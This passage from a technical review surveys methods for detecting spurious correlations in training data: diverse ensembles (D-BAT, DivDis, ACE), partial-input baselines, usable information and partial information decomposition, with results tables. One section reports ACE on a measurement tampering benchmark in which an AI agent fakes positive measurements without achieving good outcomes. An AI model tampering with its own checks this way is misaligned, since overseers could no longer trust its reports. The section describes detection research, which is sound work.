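| Digit above vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

For coloured digits, the test in the last column used five digits instead of ten, and ordinary training reached 27.1% on it. Results on the vehicle task depended most on the source of the unlabelled images. For that task, the unlabelled images in the last column showed digits above frogs, cats and other CIFAR-10 classes, but no cars or trucks.

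D-BAT fails when the network can distinguish unlabelled examples from training examples more easily than it can learn a second feature. The network can then agree with the first predictor on anything that looks like training data and give the opposite answer on the rest. A small α limits this, and Pagliardini and colleagues used values from 1 down to one millionth. Larger networks needed smaller values because they could more easily disagree with the first predictor without using a new feature.

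### How the unlabelled data decide which method works

Pagliardini and colleagues criticised mutual information as a measure of diversity. In their task, the data were points on a square, with training data in two opposite quarters and unlabelled data in the other two. The intended rule and the spurious rule gave opposite labels to every unlabelled point, so their mutual information was maximal. Minimising mutual information led to a diagonal boundary that mixed the two rules. Lee and colleagues had used a similar task, but their unlabelled points covered all four quarters, so the rules disagreed on only half of them and were independent.

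Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, showed that D-BAT and DivDis work on different kinds of unlabelled data. They assumed that the first predictor follows the spurious rule and varied how often that rule disagrees with the intended one on the unlabelled points. When the rules disagree on every point, D-BAT recovers the intended rule, while a sequential version of DivDis finds a diagonal boundary instead. When they disagree on half the points, DivDis recovers the intended rule, while D-BAT moves past it towards the opposite of the spurious rule.

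Images of a digit joined to a vehicle gave the same pattern. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the unlabelled data moved away from the best composition for each method. The accuracy of both methods fell to chance as the disagreement rate between the features approached zero, because the features were then completely correlated in the unlabelled data, as they were in the training data. A method may therefore fail to find a second predictor because of the choice of unlabelled data, even when a second feature exists.

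### Confident and selective disagreement

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, designed a loss that does not require a specific disagreement rate. The developer supplies labelled data, unlabelled data and a lower bound r on the share of unlabelled examples where the features disagree. Training with two members proceeds as follows.

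1. Both members learn the labelled examples in the usual way.
2. For each unlabelled example, the method computes the probability that the first member outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, and the probability of the reverse.
3. It selects the examples most likely to belong to each of these two groups. If there are N unlabelled examples, it normally takes Nr/2 for each group.
4. It treats the group's labels as correct for the selected examples and trains both members on them.
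5. It repeats the selection at every batch, while the bound rises gradually from zero to r.

The loss on the unlabelled data is

L_T = Σ_g (λ_g / k_g) Σ_{i in top k_g} Σⱼ ℓ(cⱼᵍ | xᵢ, θⱼ)

where g is a group such as (0, 1), k_g is the number of examples selected for it and λ_g is its weight. The label that group g assigns to member j is cⱼᵍ, θⱼ stands for that member's parameters, and ℓ is the log loss. The method ignores unlabelled examples outside the selection, so members remain free to agree on them. For datasets with unequal groups, a variant selects the most likely examples across both groups together.

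To compare this loss with the earlier ones, suppose that in the two-feature example one member outputs c and the other outputs s, both with full confidence, and that the two labels are equally common. A developer wants this pair, so an ideal loss would not penalize it on the unlabelled data.

| Features disagree on | DivDis: mutual information | D-BAT: examples penalised | ACE, r = 10%: examples penalised | ACE, r = 50%: examples penalised |
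|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% of examples | 0.42 bits | 86% | 0% | 36% |
| 50% of examples | 0 bits | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% of examples | 1 bit | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Daniels and colleagues proved the general version for two members under complete correlation. Under ACE, the correct pair has the lowest possible loss whenever each group's bound is no greater than its true share. For DivDis this holds only when the features are independent on the unlabelled data, and for D-BAT only when they always disagree. Giving the correct pair the lowest possible loss is necessary but not sufficient for finding that pair, because other pairs may have an equally low loss. Ordinary training also meets this condition under complete correlation, since every rule that fits the labels does equally well.

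The researchers tested the methods on six image and text datasets with complete correlations, setting the disagreement rate on the unlabelled data to 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They scored how well the two members matched the intended and spurious features, using test labels to pair each member with a feature. ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose, though the bound was still valid. With a bound of 50%, ACE did best at rates of 50% and above and poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. ACE is less sensitive than the older methods to the composition of the unlabelled data, but a developer still needs a fairly close bound.

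The loss may help researchers choose the bound. A valid bound requires the predictors to disagree only where the features differ, so the loss on held-out data should stay low until the bound exceeds the true rate. Daniels and colleagues found a very strong signal of this on artificial images and a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA. Their rule for choosing the bound from the loss used a threshold they set knowing the true rates, so it needs testing on other data.

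This procedure estimates how often two features disagree in the unlabelled set, not how strongly either feature predicts the training labels. If both features are balanced, a disagreement rate of d means the correlation between them is 1 − 2d. For inputs like the training data in the two-feature example, this correlation would be 0.72, the product of the features' correlations with the label (0.9 and 0.8), but those two values can't be recovered from the product alone.

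### Results on Waterbirds with conflicting examples

Daniels and colleagues also used the original Waterbirds data, where the bird conflicts with the background in 5% of the training images. Both ensemble members learned only from the bird labels. The table shows the accuracy of the member that was better at recognising the bird and of the member that was better at recognising the background.

| Method | Bird, average | Bird, worst group | Background, average |
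|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% | 68.7% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, r = 10% | 88.9% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| ACE, r = 50% | 92.8% | 70.9% | 90.7% |

The last column matters most for estimating a spurious correlation. ACE with a bound of 50% produced a good background detector without background labels. Training the second member with those labels raised its accuracy only from 90.7% to 94.8%. The same change raised D-BAT's average accuracy on birds from 60.2% to 89.6%, probably because the first member had previously learned a mixture of bird and background.

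A developer could use the background detector to count conflicting examples, but should not do so on the images that trained it. Training taught the detector to output the bird label on those images, including the conflicting ones. Held-out images from the same source would be better. Even there, a detector with 90.7% accuracy and evenly spread errors would contradict the label on

0.05 × 0.907 + 0.95 × 0.093 = 13.4%

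of images, so it would overstate the true share of 5% by a factor of more than two. Its errors are unlikely to be evenly spread, because training rewarded it for matching the label on the common combinations of bird and background. The direction of the remaining error is therefore hard to predict without checking some images by hand.

### A language-model test with tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues applied ACE to the measurement tampering detection benchmark. In each task, several measurements are meant to show whether an AI agent's actions led to a good outcome. On a trusted set of easier examples, the measurements are always accurate, so good outcomes and positive measurements are completely correlated. On a harder, untrusted set, the agent may have made the measurements positive without achieving a good outcome, and the detector has to distinguish these cases from real successes.

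The researchers treated the untrusted examples as unlabelled data and trained two members. They sought disagreement in only one direction, where the measurements are positive but the outcome is bad, because agents in the benchmark never tamper when the outcome is good. One task, about guarding a diamond in a vault, used a 350-million-parameter code model, and the other, based on generated stories, used a 1-billion-parameter text model. About 10% of the untrusted examples were fake successes, close to the researchers' 10% bound.

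The score was the probability that the detector ranks a random real success above a random fake one. The best method on both tasks was a probe trained on examples where the measurements contradicted each other, which scored 0.985 on the diamond task and 0.961 on the stories. ACE scored within 0.01 of the probe on the diamond task. On the stories, ACE scored lower than the probe but well above two simple baselines, one trained on the trusted data alone and the other trained to predict whether all measurements are positive. DivDis also beat the baselines but scored lower than ACE, particularly on the stories.

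ACE does not need contradictory measurements, so it could be useful where tampering leaves none. The experiment doesn't test that situation directly. Its conditions were also favourable, because the researchers knew the direction of disagreement and had a bound close to the true rate.

### Disagreement losses with more than two labels

A disagreement loss can fail even with unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, studied a model called a critic that should match a reference model on source data and contradict it on target data. The quantity to maximise is

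α × (disagreement rate on target data) − (disagreement rate on source data)

Gradient training cannot maximise the disagreement rate directly, because the rate does not change smoothly with a network's weights, so researchers minimise a smooth substitute. A substitute is Bayes consistent if minimising it always maximises the disagreement rate. Marchant and colleagues proved that two published substitutes are not consistent when there are more than two labels.

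One of them combines the usual log loss on source data with the following loss on target data:

−(1/(K − 1)) Σ_{k≠y} log pₖ

where K is the number of labels, y is the reference model's label and pₖ is the critic's probability for label k. The loss is lowest when the critic spreads its probability evenly over the other labels. Take three labels, α = 1.5 and an input that is equally common in both datasets. Disagreeing gains 1.5 on the target data and costs 1 on the source data, so the critic should disagree. But the substitute is lowest when the critic gives probability 0.4 to y and 0.3 to each of the other labels. The critic then still predicts y. In general, this fault occurs when the input's source density is between 1/(K − 1) and 1 times its target density multiplied by α. For an ensemble, it could hide a second feature, because the new member would keep agreeing with the old one.

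Marchant and colleagues propose −log(1 − p_y) as a replacement and present a proof that it is consistent for any number of labels. But this loss does not depend on how the critic divides the remaining probability. In the example, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 minimise it as well as 0.4, 0.6 and 0 do, and with the first set the critic again predicts y. Consistency therefore seems to need an extra condition when there are more than two labels.

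The replacement still worked better in practice, achieving the largest disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and data shift. When used to detect harmful changes in heart-disease data with five severity levels, it raised the detection score from 0.821 to 0.908 with ten target examples.

These results have limited consequences for the experiments on spurious correlation. Most of those experiments have two labels, where the two faulty losses are equivalent to the replacement and are consistent. The proof of inconsistency does not cover DivDis, ACE or D-BAT, although Marchant and colleagues note that D-BAT has no guarantee either. One version of D-BAT for several labels groups all labels other than the first member's answer. If the first member is certain, the penalty in this version becomes −log(1 − p_y), the same as the proposed replacement.

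### Architecture and pretraining

Many rules fit the training data but give different predictions on the unlabelled data, so the network's inductive bias still determines which one a new member learns. Benoit and colleagues compared architectures and pretraining methods on Waterbirds and on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects shown in several visual styles. Replacing the best choice with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

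The best architecture also depended on the unlabelled data. With the training data fixed, Benoit and colleagues could choose unlabelled examples that made a simple fully connected network find the intended feature while a ResNet-18 performed at chance. Other unlabelled examples reversed the result. The features that a set of diverse predictors uses therefore depend on the combination of training data, unlabelled data, architecture and pretraining. If no predictor in a set uses a feature, a developer should try another architecture before concluding that the feature is not predictive.

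### What the number of members shows

With two known features, two members can be enough. An ensemble may need more members if there are more features, although each added member won't necessarily find a new feature. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on the collages with two heads and then with four. The table shows the best accuracy of any head for each picture.

| Heads | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
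|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Upper limit | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Four heads did better than two but still barely detected the vehicle, even though it predicted the training label perfectly. Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from using more than two members in their experiments. They measured whether any member found the intended feature, so their result does not show that the data contained only two usable features.

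Teney and colleagues suggest that the number of ensemble members that can fit the labels while satisfying both of the method's penalties could measure how many different solutions the data allow, but they did not test this. They estimate an upper limit on this number from the number of independent directions in which the images vary, which was about 24 for the collages. The method worked well with 4 to 24 members, but larger ensembles divided the images into finer parts, so the number of members can exceed the number of features a person would list.

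It is tempting to treat the number of distinct, accurate predictors as a lower bound on the number of usable features. The two-feature example shows why this fails. Under complete correlation, the rules "c", "s", "c and s" and "c or s" all fit the training data perfectly and give different answers when the features disagree. Two features thus produce four accurate predictors. With n binary features that all equal the label in training, there are 2ⁿ combinations of values and the training data fix the answer for only two of them. The number of rules that fit is

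2^(2ⁿ − 2)

which is 4 for two features, 64 for three and 16,384 for four. A much weaker bound does follow from this formula. Five distinct rules require at least three features, and 65 require at least four.

Requiring the members to be independent removes many of the mixtures. If c and s are independent coin flips in the unlabelled data, "c" and "s" are the only independent pair among the four rules. But with three such features, the rule that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1 also fits the training data, and it is independent of each feature individually. An ensemble could therefore have four pairwise independent members with only three features. A network is unlikely to learn such a complicated rule by default, but the penalty does not exclude it.

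Even these bounds assume that every feature a member uses also predicts the label. Daniels and colleagues warn that members may disagree because of features unrelated to the label while remaining accurate on the labelled data. For example, one member could always use c, while another uses c on the training images but reverses its prediction whenever it detects the camera that took the unlabelled ones. These two predictors would be distinct and both accurate on the labelled data, even though c is the only feature they use that predicts the label.

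A developer can look for this by testing the members on images from a third source. In D-BAT, for example, the second member learned to disagree with the first on images of frogs, cats and other classes, and still reached 58.0% accuracy on cars and trucks, where ordinary training was at chance. This is evidence that the second member had learned something about the vehicles, although its accuracy was too low to measure how well the vehicles predicted the training labels.

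## Measuring a named feature with restricted predictors and information measures

A developer who suspects a particular feature can train predictors on only that part of the input and check how well they predict the label. This is a more direct test than waiting for an ensemble to find the feature, because the predictors can't use a different feature instead.

### Predictors that see only part of the input

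Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe this partial-input test in four steps.

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Remove everything else from the training and test examples.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test set.

A restricted predictor's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always giving the most common label. In the Waterbirds training set, the rule "water means waterbird" is right for 95.0% of images, but always answering "landbird" is right for 76.8%. Removing the rest of the input can also be difficult. Waterbirds has a separate picture of each background, but in an ordinary photograph the developer has to cut out the animal, and the outline of the hole may reveal what it was.

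The classic result comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. To build the SNLI and MultiNLI datasets, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on words and word pairs from the hypotheses alone. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. On the two MultiNLI test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak and colleagues, 2018) reported similar biases in several such datasets.

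The clues came from the habits of the workers, who often used words such as "nobody" and "never" in contradictions, and general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" in implied sentences. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer because workers added a purpose or a cause. The worked example in the SNLI instructions had several of these features, so it may have prompted some of the habits.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' sentences contain some of the same clues to the label.

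A successful test shows that the feature predicts the label in this dataset, but not that a model trained on the full input uses the feature, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out. Gururangan and colleagues also tried to show that full-input models use such features, by splitting the SNLI test set into examples that their restricted classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that the models rely heavily on the same clues as the restricted classifier, but the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

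A restricted predictor's success doesn't show that the feature is spurious either. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Its probability of necessity is the chance that changing it would change the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review is low on both. The word "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, because a reader often needs it to work out the label but also needs the rest of the text. When a hypothesis-only classifier uses negation, its accuracy therefore reflects both the meaning of the word and the habits of the crowd workers.

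### Why a failed test does not clear a dataset

Feng and colleagues built datasets that pass partial-input tests but have trivial solutions. In one, they put a code word in the premise (A, C or E) and another in the hypothesis (B, D or F). Each pair of code words stands for one label.

| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Implied | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Implied | Neutral |
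| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Implied |

Every code word occurs equally often with every label, so neither code word in a pair predicts the label without the other. A model given both sentences can get every label right from the two code words, without using the meaning of either sentence.

Feng and colleagues also looked for such patterns in SNLI. A classifier based on the language model BERT reached 70.1% accuracy on the hypotheses alone and 88.3% on the full input. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had missed. For example, the extra word "camera" led the model to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children in the training premises smile at cameras. The researchers regard such patterns as artefacts because the noun looks useless to a person.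 Some of the gain may come from reasonable guesswork, though, since the noun is part of the premise.

A restricted predictor can also fail because it is too weak. The small networks that missed the drains in chest X-rays could barely detect drains even when trained to do so. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of language-inference tests, likewise warns that near-chance accuracy does not guarantee that the data is free of cues. A predictor's failure rules out only patterns that its family of models can find in the part of the input it receives.

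If a pattern can be described precisely, a developer can measure it without training a classifier. In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) fitted a grammar to sentence pairs, ignoring the labels, and then calculated the mutual information between each pattern and the label. This method can find patterns that span both sentences. In SNLI, one group of patterns replaces the subject with an opposite, such as "man" with "woman". These patterns occur in 1,235 of about 65,000 training examples, and 91.1% of those examples are contradictions. They provide only about 0.02 bits of information about the label over the whole training set, because they are absent from 98% of examples. A measure that averages over the dataset can therefore be low even for a cue that is very reliable where it occurs.

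### Usable information

Accuracy is hard to compare between datasets with different labels, and ordinary mutual information ignores how hard a feature is to extract. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text does, but a classifier can do nothing with it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore defined information relative to a model family V:

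H_V(Y) = min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[∅](Y) ]

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[X](Y) ]

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true label after seeing X, and ∅ is an empty input. Usable information is how much seeing X reduces the lowest log loss that the family V can achieve. The family must be able to ignore its input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, processing the input, for example by decrypting it, can increase usable information.

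In the two-feature example, the best prediction without any input has a loss of 1 bit, and the best prediction from s has a loss of 0.47 bits. The usable information in s is the difference, 0.53 bits, for any predictor family that can read s and adjust its confidence.

The code words show how much the predictor family matters. A linear classifier that adds up separate weights for the two words gets no usable information from them. A network that can combine the words gets 1.58 bits, the maximum for three equally common labels. Murali and colleagues give an image example in which even digits have a white patch in the bottom left corner and odd digits have one in the bottom right. A fully connected network can use this cue, but a network that processes small regions separately and then pools them without regard to position cannot. They therefore call a spurious feature harmful to a model only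 if breaking its correlation with the label makes the label harder for that model to predict.

They also proved, under some assumptions, that if adding a spurious feature to a dataset lowers its average prediction depth, the feature also increases the dataset's usable information for convolutional networks.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced a version for single examples:

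PVI(x→y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

The predictor g′ is the best in the family when given the input, and g is the best when given no input. The average score over the data equals I_V. For a predictor given only s, an ordinary example scores log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.5 = 0.85 bits and a conflicting example scores −2.32 bits. The average, weighted by 90% and 10%, is again 0.53 bits.

A negative score can therefore indicate either a conflicting example or a wrong label. Some of the lowest-scoring sentences in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, were mislabelled.

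Ethayarajh and colleagues measured how much information BERT could use from different versions of the SNLI input. The table shows the average score in bits for each label.

| Input | Contradiction | Implied | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| Words in random order | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Words that both sentences share | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Hypothesis without the premise | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
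| Premise without the hypothesis | −0.02 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

The hypothesis alone provides nearly half of the usable information in the full input, and word order matters surprisingly little. The hypothesis's share is easier to interpret than an accuracy of 67% because it shows how much of what BERT can learn from the dataset is available without doing the task.

### Comparing predictors with and without the feature

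A developer may also want to know how much the suspected feature adds to the rest of the input. The conditional version of usable information measures this:

I_V(s→Y | c) = H_V(Y|c) − H_V(Y|c, s)

To estimate it, the developer trains one set of predictors on inputs without s and another on complete inputs, then subtracts the second set's lowest loss from the first's. In the two-feature example, the lowest losses are 0.286 bits without s and 0.171 bits with it, so s adds 0.115 bits once c is known.

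Training several predictors in each set helps because the definition refers to the best predictor in the family, and any single training run may fall short of it. The developer should choose the best predictor on one held-out sample and measure its loss on another, since the lowest of many losses is partly due to luck. Even then, the estimated difference can be too high or too low. For example, if training without s went badly, s will look more valuable than it is.

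Training for too long also distorts the estimate. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models on SNLI for ten passes through the data. By the end, the estimated information was at its lowest for all four, although test accuracy had fallen only slightly. The models had started assigning lower probability to the correct labels long before they started predicting wrong ones.

The same paper applies the conditional measure to a dataset of hate speech and offensive posts. The full text had 0.724 bits of usable information for BERT. A list of just 50 potentially offensive words had 0.490 bits, and 0.482 bits remained when the model was also given the post's sentiment (positive, negative or neutral). The words therefore predict the label for reasons other than sentiment. *Data Checklist* (2024) proposes unit tests for datasets that build on these measures, similar to the small automatic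 checks programmers write for code.

Xu and colleagues proved a limit on the estimation error. If the logarithm of every predicted probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|I_V − estimate| ≤ 4R + 2B √( 2 ln(1/δ) / N )

where N is the number of examples and R measures how easily the family can fit random noise. This limit is too loose for small effects. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and no probability below 1%, the second term alone is 0.33 bits, almost three times the 0.115 bits that s adds in the example.

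The predictor family also affects the conditional measure. If each predictor can use only one feature, s adds nothing to c, because c is the better predictor. If the family cannot compute c, s adds the full 0.53 bits.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The feature s has 0.53 bits of information alone but adds only 0.115 to c, so the two features must overlap. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, divides the total into four parts:

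I(Y; c, s) = Uni(s) + Uni(c) + Red + Syn

Unique information is available from one feature and not from the other. Redundant information is available from either one. Synergistic information is available only from both together. Two further equations connect these parts to quantities that a developer can calculate:

I(Y; s) = Uni(s) + Red

I(Y; s | c) = Uni(s) + Syn

The equations leave one part undetermined, so the decomposition needs an extra definition, and *A Measure of Synergy Based on Union Information* (2024) notes that classical information theory does not supply one. The most common choice is the definition that Bertschinger and colleagues gave in *Quantifying Unique Information*:

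Uni(s) = min over Q of I_Q(Y; s | c)

The minimum is over all joint distributions Q in which s and c each have the same relationship with the label as in the data. Only the relationship between s and c may change. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) explains the idea that if s has unique information, there must be some situation in which it predicts the label better than c does.

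In the two-feature example, flipping c in a random 1 in 18 examples gives a feature that matches the label in 0.95 × 17/18 + 0.05 × 1/18 = 90% of cases, the same rate as s. The distributions over which the minimum is taken therefore include one in which s is such a noisy copy of c. In that distribution, s adds no information about the label beyond what c provides, so the unique information in s is zero. The equations then give the remaining terms.

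| Part | Bits |
|---|---|
| Unique to s | 0 |
| Unique to c | 0.183 |
| Redundant | 0.531 |
| Synergistic | 0.115 |
| Total | 0.829 |

The synergy exists because the real features make their errors independently, so comparing them tells a predictor how confident to be in c.

Other definitions can give different decompositions, and one that works outcome by outcome can give negative parts. *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (2026) reports that 77.7% of the values for one unique part in a benchmark were negative under this definition, against 0.7% under another. But zero is a fairly robust result for s, because Bertschinger and colleagues' value is an upper limit for any non-negative decomposition in which unique information depends only on each feature's own relationship with the label.

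Synergy does not in itself indicate a problem. In SNLI, the premise is almost useless alone but adds about 0.6 bits to what the hypothesis provides. If BERT's usable information is a fair substitute for mutual information, nearly all of this is synergy, as it should be for a task about the relationship between two sentences. All 1.58 bits in the artificial code-word dataset are also synergy, so the decomposition cannot distinguish a real inference from an arbitrary code.

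### Unique information as a measure of spuriousness

Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, proposed measuring how spurious a dataset is by the unique information in its spurious features. The developer must first divide the input into core and spurious features.

Halder and colleagues justify the measure with Blackwell sufficiency, from decision theory. The core feature is sufficient if some random transformation of it, such as flipping it once in 18 examples, has the same relationship with the label as the spurious feature. Their first theorem is that the spurious feature has zero unique information exactly when the core feature is sufficient. If the unique information is above zero, no transformation of the core feature can replace the spurious one, and they argue that a model must then use the spurious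 feature.

Their second theorem shows that the unique information in the spurious features has properties that a measure of spuriousness should have. It never exceeds the mutual information between those features and the label. Adding more spurious features cannot lower it, and adding more core features cannot raise it.

The table compares this measure with the two simpler ones on variations of the two-feature example.

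| Dataset | s alone | s once c is known | Unique to s |
|---|---|---|---|
| c matches the label in 95% of examples, s in 90% | 0.53 | 0.115 | 0 |
| The same, but s is a noisy copy of c | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| c matches in 90%, s in 95% | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| c is random, s matches in 90% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Both always match | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The owner of the first dataset could draw quite different conclusions from these figures. The figure of 0.53 bits corresponds to the correlation of 0.8 and is the most that any predictor could learn about the label from s, which makes it the best measure of the extent of the spurious correlation. The figure of 0.115 bits is what a predictor gains from s if it already makes full use of c. It measures a well-trained model's incentive to use s, and here the gain is only in confidence.

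Zero unique information in s means that c is at least as good as s for any decision about the label. The dataset still has a spurious correlation, because the rule that outputs s is right in 90% of training examples, and a network may learn that rule if c is harder to extract. The predictor with the lowest log loss also uses s, because it uses the synergy, which is the information about the label that is available only from s and c together.

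When s is completely correlated with the label and the core feature also always matches the label, the conditional measure and the unique information are both zero. Only the information about the label in s alone reveals the spurious correlation.

### Estimates for images

A developer can't count how often each whole image occurs, so Halder and colleagues compress the images first. They separate the bird from the background with a mask, and an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images) assigns each part to one of a small number of clusters. They then count how often each combination of bird cluster, background cluster and label occurs, and calculate the decomposition from these counts.

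They tested the measure on Waterbirds and on two datasets in which a digit, the spurious feature, appears above a car or truck. For each dataset, they made a version with equal group sizes and two versions with mixed backgrounds, one adding two backgrounds together and the other joining half of each. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on every version. Each cell shows the unique information in the background or digit, in bits, followed by worst-group accuracy.

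| Training data | Waterbirds | Digit and vehicle, version 1 | Digit and vehicle, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.167; 29.8% | 0.173; 90.7% | 0.562; 79.8% |
| Equal groups | 0.0001; 86.6% | 0.0002; 91.4% | 0.246; 86.9% |
| Added backgrounds | 0.0001; 89.9% | <0.0001; 94.7% | <0.0001; 85.5% |
| Joined backgrounds | 0.0001; 93.0% | <0.0001; 96.5% | <0.0001; 87.4% |

Within each dataset, the original version had the most unique information and the lowest worst-group accuracy. Comparisons between datasets are much less reliable. Waterbirds and the first vehicle dataset had almost the same unique information score, but their worst-group accuracies differed by 61 percentage points.

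One estimate also conflicts with the theory. When group sizes are equal, the digit carries no information about the label, so by the second theorem its unique information should be zero. But the estimate for the second vehicle dataset was 0.246 bits. Either the groups were not balanced or the estimator made a large error.

Waterbirds allows a closer check because, if the picture of the bird determines the label, the correct values can be calculated from the counts of the dataset's four groups.

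| Part | From the group counts (bits) | Estimate from clusters (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to background | 0 | 0.167 |
| Unique to bird | 0.24 | <0.0001 |
| Redundant | 0.54 | 0.006 |
| Synergistic | 0 | 0.018 |

The estimates imply that the bird provides only 0.006 bits of information about its own label, when the true figure is 0.78. This is probably because the autoencoder is not given the labels, so its clusters capture whatever is visually prominent instead of the species. The score is therefore a property of the compressed images. It may still predict which feature a network will rely on more, since a background that is easy to cluster is probably easy to learn, but it then measures availability as well as correlation. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in a dataset can greatly alter the values.

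A revised version, *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), compares several candidate measures on simple examples and counterexamples before proposing a new one. The paper reports that the new measure agreed with worst-group accuracy and similar results across six benchmark datasets. The method still requires the developer to separate core features from spurious ones.

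Partial-input tests can provide some of the same information without clusters. Subtracting the equation for c from the one for s removes the redundant part:

Uni(s) − Uni(c) = I(Y; s) − I(Y; c)

A developer can estimate the right-hand side by training one set of predictors on the background alone and another on the bird alone, then comparing their losses on held-out images. For Waterbirds the correct value is −0.24 bits, so the bird is the more informative feature. A positive value from trained networks would show that the background is easier for them to use, since the group counts rule out the possibility that it is more informative.

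## Comparing many separately trained models

A partial-input test has to remove everything except the suspected feature. This is hard when the feature is spread through an image, as signs of a patient's sex are in a chest X-ray. A developer can instead leave the images whole and train several models on different data, for different tasks or by different methods. The developer then looks for the effect of the correlation in the differences between the models.

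### Which image regions three models rely on

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou et al., 2025) introduced OSCAR, a method that compares three classifiers. The test model is trained to predict the label on data in which an attribute such as sex may correlate with it. The balanced model is trained to predict the same label on data in which the attribute and the label are roughly independent. The attribute model is trained on that balanced data to predict the attribute. The comparison has five steps.

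1. Compute a heatmap for every test image and every model.
2. Divide the images into regions, using a grid, the edges in the images or an anatomical atlas, and average the heatmap within each region.
3. Rank the regions of each image from most to least important.
4. Take the median rank of each region over all test images, which gives one profile per model.
5. Correlate the profiles of the test model and the attribute model after removing what the balanced model's profile explains.

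The last step is a partial correlation. If r_ta is the correlation between the profiles of the test and attribute models, and r_tb and r_ab are their correlations with the balanced model's profile, then

ρ = (r_ta − r_tb r_ab) / √( (1 − r_tb²)(1 − r_ab²) )

Suppose r_tb and r_ab are both 0.7. If r_ta is 0.5, ρ is 0.02, because the balanced model accounts for nearly all the similarity. If r_ta is 0.9, ρ is 0.80, which suggests that the test model relies more than the balanced model does on regions that help predict the attribute.

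Achara and colleagues tested this on hair colour and gender in CelebA, on fluid around the lungs and sex in the CheXpert chest X-rays, and on Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans from the ADNI study. They trained the test models on extremely skewed data. In CelebA and CheXpert, only 50 of 10,000 training images were conflicting examples, which gives a correlation of 0.99. In ADNI, 29 of 1,347 scans were conflicting examples, which gives a correlation of 0.95.

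| Dataset | Network | Partial correlation | Attribute readable from features, skewed data | Attribute readable from features, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| CelebA | InceptionV3 | 0.85–0.86 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| CheXpert | ResNet-50 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| CheXpert | InceptionV3 | 0.76–0.80 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| ADNI | 3D ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

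The ranges cover different ways of dividing the images. All the partial correlations are high, but they vary from 0.76 to 0.97 across the four rows with the same correlation in the data.

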